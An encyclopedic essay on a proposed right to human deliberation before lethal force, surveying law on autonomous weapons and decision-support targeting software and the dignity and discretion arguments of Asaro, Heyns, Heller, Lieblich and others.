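# A right to human deliberation before lethal force: grounds, content and objections

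## What is proposed, and the law it would join

A right to human deliberation before lethal force would entitle a person whom soldiers or police are about to kill to have a human being first consider whether the killing is lawful and should go ahead, with the power to call it off. No treaty grants such a right in those words. The idea comes from a long debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and, more recently, about software that proposes targets for people to approve. In July 2025, Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras, three scholars from Brazilian universities, named the idea when they ended their short essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'* by announcing a new human right, "the right to hesitation".

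The authors argue that calculation alone cannot settle whether to kill, how, under what conditions and when to stop. These questions require moral reflection, and in their view moral decisions depend on the human capacity to hesitate. A machine may run complex algorithms, follow elaborate protocols or check its result several times, but it cannot pause for ethical reflection. The authors trace this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in the 1960s against handing morally complex decisions to machines. They add that soldiers who work among fast automated systems may stop hesitating too, because the systems change what soldiers do and what they stop doing.

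Taken literally, the claim that machines cannot hesitate is wrong, because an engineer can build in a delay or a level of confidence below which the weapon does not fire. "Hesitate" must here mean to reconsider whether to act at all, which a delay does not provide. "Deliberation" is therefore a better word than "hesitation" for what a legal right would have to protect, since a bored operator who waits two seconds before pressing the button has hesitated without weighing anything.

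Almeida and his co-authors name the right at the end of their essay but leave out four things a court would need to know: who holds it, against whom, what the holder may demand, and how anyone would show afterwards that the hesitation was missing.

### Whose right it would be

A right has a holder, to whom the matching duty is owed. If Anna lends Ben money, Ben owes the repayment to Anna, and she may demand it, let him off or sue him. Many legal duties are not owed to any particular person. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road has broken the law and the state may fine him, but he has wronged no particular person and nobody can sue. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, creates a similar duty by requiring states to review whether new weapons are lawful. A state that skips the review breaches the treaty, but Article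 36 gives the person whom the weapon later kills no claim over the missing review.

The "right to hesitation" could belong to the person targeted. The state would owe that person a human decision, and a killing without one would be a wrong even if a careful officer would have ordered the same shot. This is close to the view of the late Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who tied the demand for a human decision to the dignity of the target. One difficulty is that the holder of the right is usually dead by the time it is breached. Human rights law partly addresses this through the UN principles on remedies, which *Human dignity, moral damage, and killings by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) quotes. They extend the term "victim", where appropriate, to the immediate family and dependants, who can then bring the claim.

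The word "hesitation" fits the soldier or police officer better, since the person with the weapon is the one who hesitates. Read this way, the right is a freedom not to fire, which its holder would assert against superiors and against any arrangement that removes the moment of choice. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case for human control on this freedom, since the laws of war permit a soldier to kill an enemy fighter but never oblige him to.

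The phrase may also name a public interest in how states use force, rather than a right that any individual holds. Much of the 2025 essay reads more naturally this way, since it is concerned with what "wars without hesitation" do to armed forces, international law and human rights as a whole. Such an interest can justify bans, inspections and training rules without giving anyone a personal claim.

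These readings can diverge in practice, so a law drafted to serve one would not reliably serve the others. Suppose an officer at a screen has full authority to reject a proposed strike but approves it in a second without looking. She was free to refuse, but the man she kills got no deliberation. Now suppose she thinks hard and wants to refuse, but her commander, having thought just as hard, orders her to fire. Two people have deliberated about the target, but the officer has lost her freedom to decide. Whether the public interest suffers in either case depends on facts beyond the single strike, such as how often careless approvals occur.

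### The weapons and the people who use them

An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. This definition has hardly changed since Heyns (2013) described such weapons in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, explains how they work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", a generalized description of, say, a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or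 when, or where.

A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet this definition. Landmines meet it, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) and the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. Armed forces today use most such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as armed forces use the weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

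States have worked on a definition of their own under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The draft definition in *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), written by an expert group of governments, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. According to a United Nations machine transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that a later version covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their makers designed them for. A system still falls under the description if attackers choose a category of target and leave the system to find and pick the individual objects within it. The chair distinguished this from a case in which the attackers have themselves identified a particular enemy formation. The group adopted its report by consensus that month, but Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States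 block legal rules on AI weapons* that the treaty's review conference agreed in November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Decision-support systems fall outside all these definitions. They process large amounts of data and make a recommendation, which may be a target, and a person then approves or rejects it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* warns that people may rely too heavily on the output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Shany and Shereshevsky give the example of a commander who is using such a tool during heavy fighting. The tool's output indicates that a particular residential building contains a weapons cache and no civilians, and the commander may not question it.

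Military writers sort human involvement by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding and striking a target.

| The person's role | Usual name | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | In the loop | No attack |
| Supervises and can stop an attack | On the loop | The attack goes ahead |
| Only activates the weapon | Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead |

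The line between the lower two rows is blurred. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. Its commander can switch it off, so in a sense he supervises it. The same holds for the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, but they work too fast for a human to watch and react. The entry concludes that the difference is one of degree.

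For a right to deliberation, what happens if the human does nothing matters more than the name. A supervisor can refuse an attack, which is part of what deliberation requires, but the attack can also be completed without her having considered it. An approver must act before anyone dies, though she may only click a button. A rule against autonomous weapons would therefore not secure deliberation by itself, because it would still allow someone to approve a software recommendation carelessly. Many campaigners and some governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which is meant to exclude such cases, but its meaning is disputed. Shany and Shereshevsky use it for a human operator's ability to intervene in the actual targeting decision at some point during the attack, which both approvers and supervisors have.

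### Two bodies of law on killing

International human rights law sets out what states owe to individuals, and it applies in peace and in war. Its central rule here is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966): "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The scope of this rule depends on the meaning of "arbitrarily". Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, reports that the negotiators meant the word to cover unjust killings as well as unlawful ones. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, considers a killing arbitrary if it is unlawful, inappropriate or unjust, or if it lacks predictability or due process. The Committee also considers necessity and proportionality.

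UN standards of 1979 and 1990 turn this into practical rules for the police. Officers may use force only when strictly necessary and only in proportion to the aim. They may use firearms only against grave dangers, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and lethal force is a last resort. The officer must judge whether a warning, a retreat or an arrest would be enough with this person at this moment.

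International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs the fighting itself. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are surrendering, or whom wounds or sickness have put out of action, are protected as well.
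- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that its planners expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide upon an attack must take feasible care to spare civilians, for instance by checking what the target is.

Soldiers and police therefore follow different rules on when they may kill. A police officer may not shoot a wanted man in his sleep, because he threatens nobody and can be arrested, but a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy soldier, who is a lawful target because he belongs to the opposing forces, unless he has surrendered or is wounded. Some lawyers, and the ICRC in its 2009 guidance, have argued for a duty to capture where possible, but Shany and Shereshevsky note that no explicit rule imposes one and that influential states and commentators rejected the idea. "Proportionality"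 also has a different meaning in war. Police must weigh the harm to the suspect, whereas a military attacker weighs only the harm to civilians and does not count the enemy soldier's death.

The proposed right would add less to the rules for policing than to the rules for war. Police rules already call for a judgement about the individual when force is used, but it is unsettled whether a human must make that judgement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concludes that weapons built to attack people autonomously would likely be incompatible with the police rules. In war, a commander may lawfully order an attack on a whole unit without considering its members individually, so a right to deliberation about each of them would be a large change.

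Both bodies of law can apply to the same killing. Where they conflict, the International Court of Justice gives priority to the more specific law, a principle known as lex specialis. In the conduct of hostilities that is usually humanitarian law, so a killing in battle that respects distinction and proportionality would not normally count as arbitrary. Which law takes priority is less settled under military occupation or in counter-terrorism operations. Human rights law gives individuals claims against states, whereas the targeting rules of humanitarian law mostly address commanders and the parties to the conflict. A proposed "right" therefore fits readily into human rights law, but its proponents must then show how it applies in war.

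### Where the positions part

Supporters of the right hold that a state may not kill a person without a human decision. Some base this on dignity, others on the idea that anyone permitted to kill is also free not to. Opponents reply that, under the law of war, whether an attack is lawful does not depend on who or what carries out the steps leading to it. A middle position would require states, preferably by treaty, to keep human judgement and control over weapons, but would not give individuals an enforceable right.

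The dispute is partly about what the law already requires. The ICRC maintains that human beings must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out, and cannot delegate this to a machine. But with an autonomous weapon, they make that assessment when they activate it, for every strike that might follow, which falls short of deliberating about a particular person. According to the United Nations transcript of the expert group's September 2026 session, Türkiye stated its understanding that references to human judgement and control set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

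People also disagree about whether deliberation can be a legal standard at all. A tribunal can read a log and measure how long an officer paused, but it cannot tell whether the officer was thinking, and a rule may not protect anyone if compliance with it cannot be tested.

The remaining question, a factual one, is whether faster machines would make fewer deadly mistakes than people. If they would, insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths, including among civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want human control even over machines that obey the law better than soldiers, accept that a dramatic enough improvement could override their argument.

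## The case from dignity: nobody may be killed without a human decision

Some supporters of a right to human deliberation would keep it even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They hold that a state wrongs anyone it kills without a human decision, even if the weapon is accurate and the target is lawful. Most later writers on the subject cite Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The group called for international talks on a ban.

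### Why the authority to kill cannot pass to a machine

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, begins with the rights to life and to due process. A state may override them only under limited conditions, and somebody has to establish that those conditions hold in each case. In war this means applying the rules of distinction and proportionality, and Asaro argues that this takes more than sorting people into two categories. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, for example, soldiers may attack a civilian for joining the fighting only if his act is likely to harm military operations, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. The harm must also follow from the act in one causal step, and he must be acting to support one side against another. A man who shoots at soldiers to defend his family from an unlawful attack does not meet the last condition, but somebody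 must understand his intentions and his situation to recognize this. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because it requires weighing lives against military aims, and neither has a fixed value.

Asaro's main argument does not depend on whether better software might one day manage all this. He holds that human judgement is part of justice itself. Laws are always incomplete, so judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries have to work out whether a general rule fits a particular case. Due process, as he understands it, makes this deliberation publicly accountable. It lets a person question the rule and its application, and appeal to human understanding. A defendant judged by a program would lack this opportunity, even if the program reached the same verdicts as a good judge. Asaro therefore holds that no level of performance would qualify a machine to take over these decisions.

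Asaro then argues that an army delegates authority to use force from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and that at every level a human being holds it and answers for it. A commander who delegates a decision must still supervise the subordinate who makes it. A machine cannot answer for anything, so nobody can delegate this authority to it. Asaro concludes that individuals, armed forces and states have a duty not to let machines start lethal force unless a human being has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".

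The duty requires more than a person in front of a screen. That person needs time to deliberate, suitable training and enough information, and must answer for the result. Asaro imagines a poorly trained operator who presses a button for each target as a list streams past, and who "may be no better than an automaton". The duty would therefore also cover the careless use of decision-support software. Asaro does not object to the software itself, and would want soldiers to have it as an adviser if it could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier.

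Asaro states a duty of human deliberation before lethal force and proposes a treaty to establish it. He does not propose that individuals should be able to bring claims, but he derives the duty from the rights of the people who face lethal force, so little more is needed to argue for an individual right. If the state must deliberate because the target has a right to due process, then killing the target without deliberation wrongs that person.

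The comparison with a court is the weak point. A defendant hears the charge, answers it and can appeal. An enemy soldier under fire gets none of this, even from a human gunner, and the laws of war let the gunner shoot him because of the side he is on. Due process in battle can mean at most that somebody considers the killing without hearing from the target. This is much less than a court provides, and Asaro's claim that no machine could ever supply due process loses much of its force when the term means only this.

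### Life and dignity as separate claims

Christof Heyns adopted Asaro's argument and added to it. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he asked states to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they agreed on how to deal with them. By 2017 he was arguing, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, that states should prohibit weapons without meaningful human control even if such weapons would save lives. He separates the question of whether machines can target people properly from whether they should. The second question matters most for people whom the laws of war do not protect, namely enemy fighters and civilians whose deaths the law tolerates as incidental to an attack.

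The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller is the sharpest critic of this position. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2023) starts from a 2016 passage by Heyns, who wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. Heyns wrote that each time, "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold".

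This argument rests on two claims about two different rights. The first concerns the right to life. International law forbids arbitrary killing, and Heyns follows Asaro in holding that human beings have no authority to use force without applying their minds. Since they cannot delegate authority they do not have, a killing that no person has thought about is arbitrary, even if the person killed was a lawful target. As far as possible, somebody must "sign off" on the conclusion that force is necessary in the particular case.

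The timing of the human decision matters because whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon decides to kill "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios". Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life because they prevent judges from weighing the individual case. Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court relied partly on the dignity of the people on board. For Heyns, part of the wrong was that the legislature had ruled on a hypothetical case. This comparison is imperfect, since the minister would still have had to decide during the hijacking.

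Heyns responds to the possible objection that a computer is the least arbitrary decision-maker because it treats like cases alike. He argues that war seldom presents the same situation twice and that a consistent rule can be too blunt to account for the differences. He adds that genocide is also consistent, so consistency is not a virtue in itself.

His claim about dignity concerns how the state treats the person it kills. Heyns borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that everyone is owed "equal concern and respect" as a separate and irreplaceable individual. An autonomous weapon, he argues, reduces a person to an object that happened to come within range. The target cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, because there is no human on the other side. Heyns admits that such an appeal is often hopeless in modern war. But he thinks the possibility matters to people while they are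 alive, and that knowing a machine might kill them affects their dignity now. He argues that the weapon also harms the citizens in whose name it kills, because they lose the chance to act as moral agents.

The two claims have different legal bases. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly recognises a right to dignity, and the African Commission, which oversees the Charter, reads it together with the right to life as protecting a "dignified life". The European Convention on Human Rights contains no separate right to dignity, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing. Outside Africa, then, a lawyer would do better to begin with the claim about arbitrary killing, which also has a fairly definite test, whether anyone deliberated. Heyns partly connects the two claims, however, because he considers dignity the deeper value that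 the lack of deliberation harms.

He also came to think the right requires less deliberation. In 2016 he wanted a fresh decision in each instance, but in 2017 he wrote that deliberation must occur somewhere in the process leading to an attack, not necessarily for every release of force. He allowed that programming the weapon might be enough control if people keep a real power to override it and events do not move too fast for them to use it.

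### Whether the programmer has already decided

Heller thinks the whole argument rests on mistaking machines for people. An autonomous weapon follows a rule rather than making a decision. The rule might be to aim and fire if the camera image matches the database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise to keep searching. The people who wrote the rule and switched the weapon on have decided to kill, so every death results from a human decision. Heller notes that even Robert Sparrow, a firm critic of these weapons, grants that one may see the robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another.

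He is right that the weapon is a tool, and supporters of a right to human deliberation can admit this without weakening their case much. They can object that no human being considered this death, rather than that a machine considered it badly. They then also avoid having to explain why it should matter that a weapon cannot understand the value of life, when a bullet cannot either.

The remaining difference is between deciding about a class and deciding about a person. Heller himself says that someone who fires a rifle or a guided bomb usually picks a specific target or group, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon sends it after a general class of targets over a wide area. Suppose an officer activates such a weapon at dawn against enemy soldiers in a valley. By noon the fighting has moved on, and one of those soldiers is walking away from it alone. He has not surrendered and is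 still a lawful target. The officer's decision covers him only because he fits the description. Nobody has considered whether to kill him in particular, and a person who looked at noon might have decided against it.

The ICRC made the related point in 2018 that a user who does not know exactly what the weapon will hit arguably applies no intent to the specific attack. Heller replies that armed forces have used such weapons for decades without ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter crew fires it at a sonar contact. The CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Soldiers also fire at suspected positions to make an enemy reveal himself, or spread their fire across an area without knowing exactly who is in it.

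These examples are strong evidence against the idea that autonomous weapons are the first to separate the decision from the death. They are weaker evidence that the separation is harmless, since a long practice may be a bad one. The examples also differ in how closely the decision is tied to present facts. The helicopter crew has a sonar contact and reason to think that a submarine is there now, and the weapon acts soon after the decision. The crew that laid a CAPTOR expected only that a submarine might come, so their decision may be long out of date when somebody dies.

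Heyns relies on this kind of closeness in time and space. He imagines an enemy commander in a building that also holds civilians. A person identifies the commander as the target, and a weapon enters the building, finds him and strikes soon after its release. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, although the machine carries out the last steps alone. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, is stricter. She thinks human involvement in the programming phase is not enough, and wants a person always to be able to approve or reject a targeting decision, whoever or whatever selected the target. A law would have to specify how many minutes or square kilometres make a decision too general, but neither Heyns nor Perišić does so.

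### Whether this indignity differs from others

Other critics accept that autonomous weapons offend human dignity but argue that other weapons do too. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rest the case for it on dignity alone. If killing in war always violates dignity, then killing with rifles does too. If the violation lies in extreme suffering, chemical and nuclear weapons are at least as bad. She cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who holds that dignity consists of a few basic individual rights, such as a minimum quality of life and freedom from severe humiliation. Civilians who live in dread of autonomous weapons may lose these, but so may civilians who live under the threat of remotely controlled missiles and drones.

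Birnbacher looks at what victims suffer, and by that measure the objection succeeds, but Asaro and Heyns object to how the killing came about. Asaro notes that earlier arms treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects, whereas the treaty he proposes would deal with how people decide to use them. When an officer orders a gas attack, the victims die horribly and the law rightly forbids it, but a human has still decided to kill them. Sharkey lists a version of the narrower claim, that killing requires a human decision, as a possible answer to the objection and does not refute it. Her main complaint is that people disagree about what dignity means, and she finds the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters more convincing.

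Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, give the opposite advice. They agree that machines cannot yet distinguish civilians from combatants, but warn that this argument could stop holding if the technology improves. The argument also implies that attacking soldiers with such weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are safe. Birnbacher thinks soldiers have little cause for complaint, since they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Rosert and Sauer insist that soldiers have dignity too, and that the weapon turns any victim into "a data point". Some object that the victim is dead either way. Rosert and Sauer answer that the manner of killing matters to the person dying and to the society that kills, which risks losing touch with humanitarian norms once no soldier bears the burden of killing.

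As for vagueness, they observe that the laws of war already depend on vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. This answers the objection only partly, because a commander applying the proportionality rule at least knows what to compare, and the idea of dignity doesn't give her that guidance. The "data point" image also applies to more than autonomous weapons. If a person approves a man's name on a computer-generated list without stopping to think about him, he is a data point too.

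Even if killing without a human decision is a distinct violation of dignity, observers may be unable to detect it, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker argues in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can work either autonomously or under remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only its operator knows which mode it was in, and therefore whether the victim's dignity was violated. Baker concedes that an unseen violation is still a violation, as with a peeping Tom who never gets caught, but he considers such violations an odd foundation for the laws of war, which deal almost entirely with physical harm.

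The concession removes most of the moral objection but leaves a practical problem of proof, which may be worse than Baker supposes. The peeping Tom knows what he did, but an operator who approves a target in a hurry may honestly believe that she considered it.

Baker also says that the moral use of the word "dignity" is recent, and that some people might resist it as a Western and individualistic idea. He notes that China's written submissions to the UN expert group contained essentially every major ethical objection to these weapons except the one from dignity. The African Charter is some evidence against the view that dignity is Western and individualistic, because the African Commission explains a dignified life through communal values, according to which the worth of one person's life depends on the lives of others.

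Perišić, who reviews both camps, finds that most critics of the dignity argument do not deny that violations are possible, but doubt that this justifies a total ban. She sees some merit in both sides and proposes to reconcile them through human control, though she warns that automation bias and the speed of the systems may undermine it. Her proposal that a person must be able to reject every target is closer to a right to deliberation than a ban would be, since it also covers targets that software only recommends. However, it does not ensure that the person deliberates before deciding whether to reject a target.

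### Respect without a ban

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, asks whether a weapon could show people enough respect by behaving well. His basic standard for actions in a just war is that they must be militarily necessary, distinguish fighters from non-combatants, avoid targeting non-combatants and keep incidental harm to them as low as possible. A weapon that acts like a responsible soldier meets this standard, whether or not anyone deliberates.

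Kahn supports this with a series of invented cases. In the first, an officer has to capture a strategic point, and the only soldiers available will probably attack civilians on the way. She also has advanced autonomous weapons that tell civilians from fighters very reliably. Kahn thinks respect for dignity permits her to send the machines, and requires her to if capturing the point would also prevent large-scale abuses of civilians. He then adds a second company of soldiers who would behave properly, but less reliably than the machines, and concludes that she should still send the machines unless some other reason counts against it.

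He grants for the sake of argument that sending a machine to kill people may show contempt for them, treating them like vermin in a derelict building. But he considers some violations of dignity more serious than others. Torture, rape and enslavement violate what he calls basic dignity, because they damage a person's ability to direct their own life. He argues that failing to protect civilians when one could do so belongs in the same group, but contempt for enemy soldiers does not. When protecting basic dignity conflicts with avoiding such contempt, he gives priority to basic dignity.

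Kahn's standard offers the enemy soldier very little, because three of its four conditions protect other people. Anyone who thinks that soldiers also have a claim to consideration will reject it from the start. His cases also leave out an option that Asaro would raise, which is for the officer to use the machines' sensors and approve each strike herself. To rule this out, Kahn would have to add that her approval takes too long or makes the results worse, so that more civilians die.

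With that addition the conflict is real, and Heyns accepts that more civilians may die. He notes that human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even where more of it would make people safer. But torture is wrong whoever orders it, whereas here the same killing would have been lawful if a person had considered it first. The missing decision alone therefore has to outweigh the additional civilian deaths, which is plausible if there are few of them but hard to believe if there are many. Kahn wrote in July 2022 that such weapons could be expected to outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers in few if any settings, so his cases test the principle and do not describe a choice that officers then faced.

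### Artillery, landmines and a piloted drone

Older ways of killing help show how much the dignity argument would forbid. Gunners who lay down barrage fire fill an area with shells instead of aiming at a given target, and they seldom know who is there. If a human must consider each person before killing him, most of this fire is wrong, and so is a good deal of bombing. A supporter of the right can accept that conclusion, but she is then proposing to change war in general, not just responding to a new kind of weapon.

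The softer position that Heyns took in 2017 avoids this result because it requires deliberation about the attack. An artillery commander can meet that requirement, since she has recent reports, decides on this bombardment at this hour and can call it off until the guns fire. But nobody has treated the men under the shells as separate and irreplaceable individuals, which was the reason for invoking dignity. Supporters can therefore keep artillery lawful only by giving up part of their argument's appeal.

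Landmines fail on either version. A soldier buries the mine, and a footstep sets it off months or years later, when the soldier knows nothing about who is walking there or whether the war is still going on. Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, but Rosert and Sauer recount that campaigners won the ban by showing that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The treaty is therefore a precedent for protecting civilians, and we cannot infer from it whether states think an enemy soldier has a right to a human decision.

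A remotely piloted strike should clearly meet the requirement of a human decision, because the crew watch a person on a screen, decide and fire. Asaro does not class the Predator and Reaper drones as autonomous. But Heller quotes one drone pilot for whom the work was "like a video game", and adds that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may well feel the weight of doing so. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks respect depends on what the killer feels, since some human killers don't feel that weight. Heyns can reply that people at least have the capacity for such reflection and machines never will. That reply works only if the right protects the opportunity to deliberate, so that a responsible person must have the time, information and power to consider the attack and refuse it, whatever she feels.

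The version of the argument that withstands all three cases therefore requires a person who knows the present situation to consider the particular attack, with a real chance to stop it. Artillery and piloted drones can meet this requirement unless their crews are careless. Mines cannot, and neither can a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for hours after its release. A short autonomous attack in a confined space, like the one on Heyns's commander, might meet it. In war, then, the dignity argument supports neither a ban on all autonomous weapons nor a right of each soldier to individual consideration.

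Asaro means his principle to cover police work, border control and the guarding of prisoners as well as war. The stronger version, which requires somebody to consider the individual before killing him, is much easier to accept in policing than in war, because the rules of policing already depend on the individual. In war, this version would disrupt the lawful practice of shelling an area, but the police have no such practice.

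## The case from discretion: those who may kill must be free not to

Asaro's comparison between killing in war and judging a defendant does not explain why a state should owe its enemies anything like due process. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two legal scholars then at Israeli universities, tried to provide a reason in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) and again in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016). They argue that a modern army often holds power over individuals much as a government agency does, and must therefore use its judgement in each case. Shany and Shereshevsky instead start from the fact that the laws of war let soldiers kill enemy fighters but never require them to.

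### War as a form of government

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to a United Nations meeting of experts, Lieblich (2016) contrasts modern wars with an older view of war. The Lieber Code, the Union army's rules of 1863, treated the enemy's citizens as enemies who had to expect the hardships of war. On this view, two collectives fought each other, and neither owed the other's members individual consideration. Today, Lieblich says, most wars set a state against an armed group, often in a failing state where no accountable government protects the inhabitants. The attacking state decides what happens to these people and may be the only body able to protect them. He argues that the attacking state must therefore meet the minimum standards that bind officials who hold power over others.

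Those standards come from administrative law, the law on how public bodies take decisions. Suppose a law lets a city council give grants to "households in hardship". To save time, the council decides to refuse everyone who earns more than €30,000 a year. A woman who earns €31,000 applies and explains that she pays for her disabled son's care, but a clerk sees her income and rejects her without reading further. The council may use the income limit as a guide, and it might lawfully have refused her after considering her case. But by applying the limit automatically, it failed to use the judgement that the law required. Lawyers call this "fettering" discretion, and Lieblich cites a British case, *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, for the rule against it.

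He gives two reasons for the rule. Officials show the woman respect by considering her particular case. They also make better decisions over time, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every situation it will apply to.

Lieblich uses "bound discretion" to describe a decision fixed in advance, so that nobody weighs the individual case. An autonomous weapon kills on this basis, which he considers arbitrary in itself, even if a particular strike turns out well. He reads the First Additional Protocol's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians as a duty to keep using judgement up to the last moment before firing. He thinks a weapon cannot do this for its user while it lacks metacognition, the ability to think about its own thinking. His objection is therefore less permanent than Asaro's, since a machine with that ability might satisfy him.

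Defenders of these weapons reply that the programmers have already exercised discretion. Lieblich thinks this restates the problem, because they did so too early to consider the person the weapon now faces. He thinks the commander who launches the weapon is hardly better placed. If she can foresee exactly what it will do, it is too simple to comply with the complicated rules of war, and if she can't, she has not really judged the attacks it will make. If she can adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous at all. He also doesn't think it would help to make the weapon stop in complex situations, because recognizing complexity takes judgement.

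This reasoning works less well in simple surroundings. A weapon that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea could be predictable and lawful. Lieblich doubts that such surroundings are common enough in modern war to matter. Like the softer version of the dignity argument, his reasoning counts against landmines but allows ordinary shells, which land before the facts are likely to change. He even thinks that more advanced weapons could be worse than mines in one respect, because a commander who knows that a mine is stupid will probably limit its use, but she may trust a sophisticated weapon to exercise discretion for her.

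Lieblich finds further support in how states treat their own citizens. The 1995 European data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. He questions whether states that restrict such decisions about their own people may impose them on others. The directive is also a helpful precedent for a right to human deliberation because it gave the right to the person affected rather than merely instructing officials.

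The argument is harder to extend to enemy soldiers, because they are fighting the state and it seems odd to say that the state governs them. Lieblich replies that a government keeps some duties even towards a known terrorist. He then asks why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers. If the reason is that they belong to the other army, there is nothing left to weigh. If the reason is that they are presumed to be dangerous, somebody must watch for signs that a particular soldier no longer is, for instance because he is wounded. Lieblich concedes that the law has traditionally followed the first view, and that recent challenges to that view may describe what the law should become rather than what it is.

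His description of war fits a foreign army occupying a town, or a state hunting suspected militants in a country it does not govern, but not two armies facing each other across a front. Heller notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used drones that can attack without human intervention, though people normally supervise them. Lieblich expected states to deploy autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states, but Russia and Ukraine are states with large armies, and the comparison with government is weakest in a war between such states.

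### A permission that nobody has to use

Shany and Shereshevsky do not need that comparison. They are also dissatisfied with the usual appeals to human reflection, because they find it unclear why a programmer's decision to kill should be morally worse than a soldier's. They therefore turn to the structure of the law, where they find something that the soldier can do and the weapon can't. In their view, the permission to kill is a compromise with the terrible conditions of war, and nobody has to use that permission to the full.

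Their main illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as the political philosopher Michael Walzer retells it in *Just and Unjust Wars*. An enemy soldier, probably carrying a message to an officer, jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admits he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but says he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature.

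The runner was a lawful target. Walzer collects several such stories, in which soldiers decline to shoot enemies who are bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun, and he stresses that no rule forbade them to fire. He still thinks their refusal is central to what the rules of war are about, because in refusing they recognize the enemy as a person whose life is worth as much as their own.

In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus agrees with Heller that such weapons only carry out the targeting decisions of their programmers. But he argues that a machine in Orwell's place would lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". A human can put the gun down because he pities the "poor sod" in front of him. Heyns worries more about the results. Soldiers sometimes hold back because a killing would be "lawful, but it's awful", and if armies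 set their weapons to use all the force the law allows, the weapons will kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

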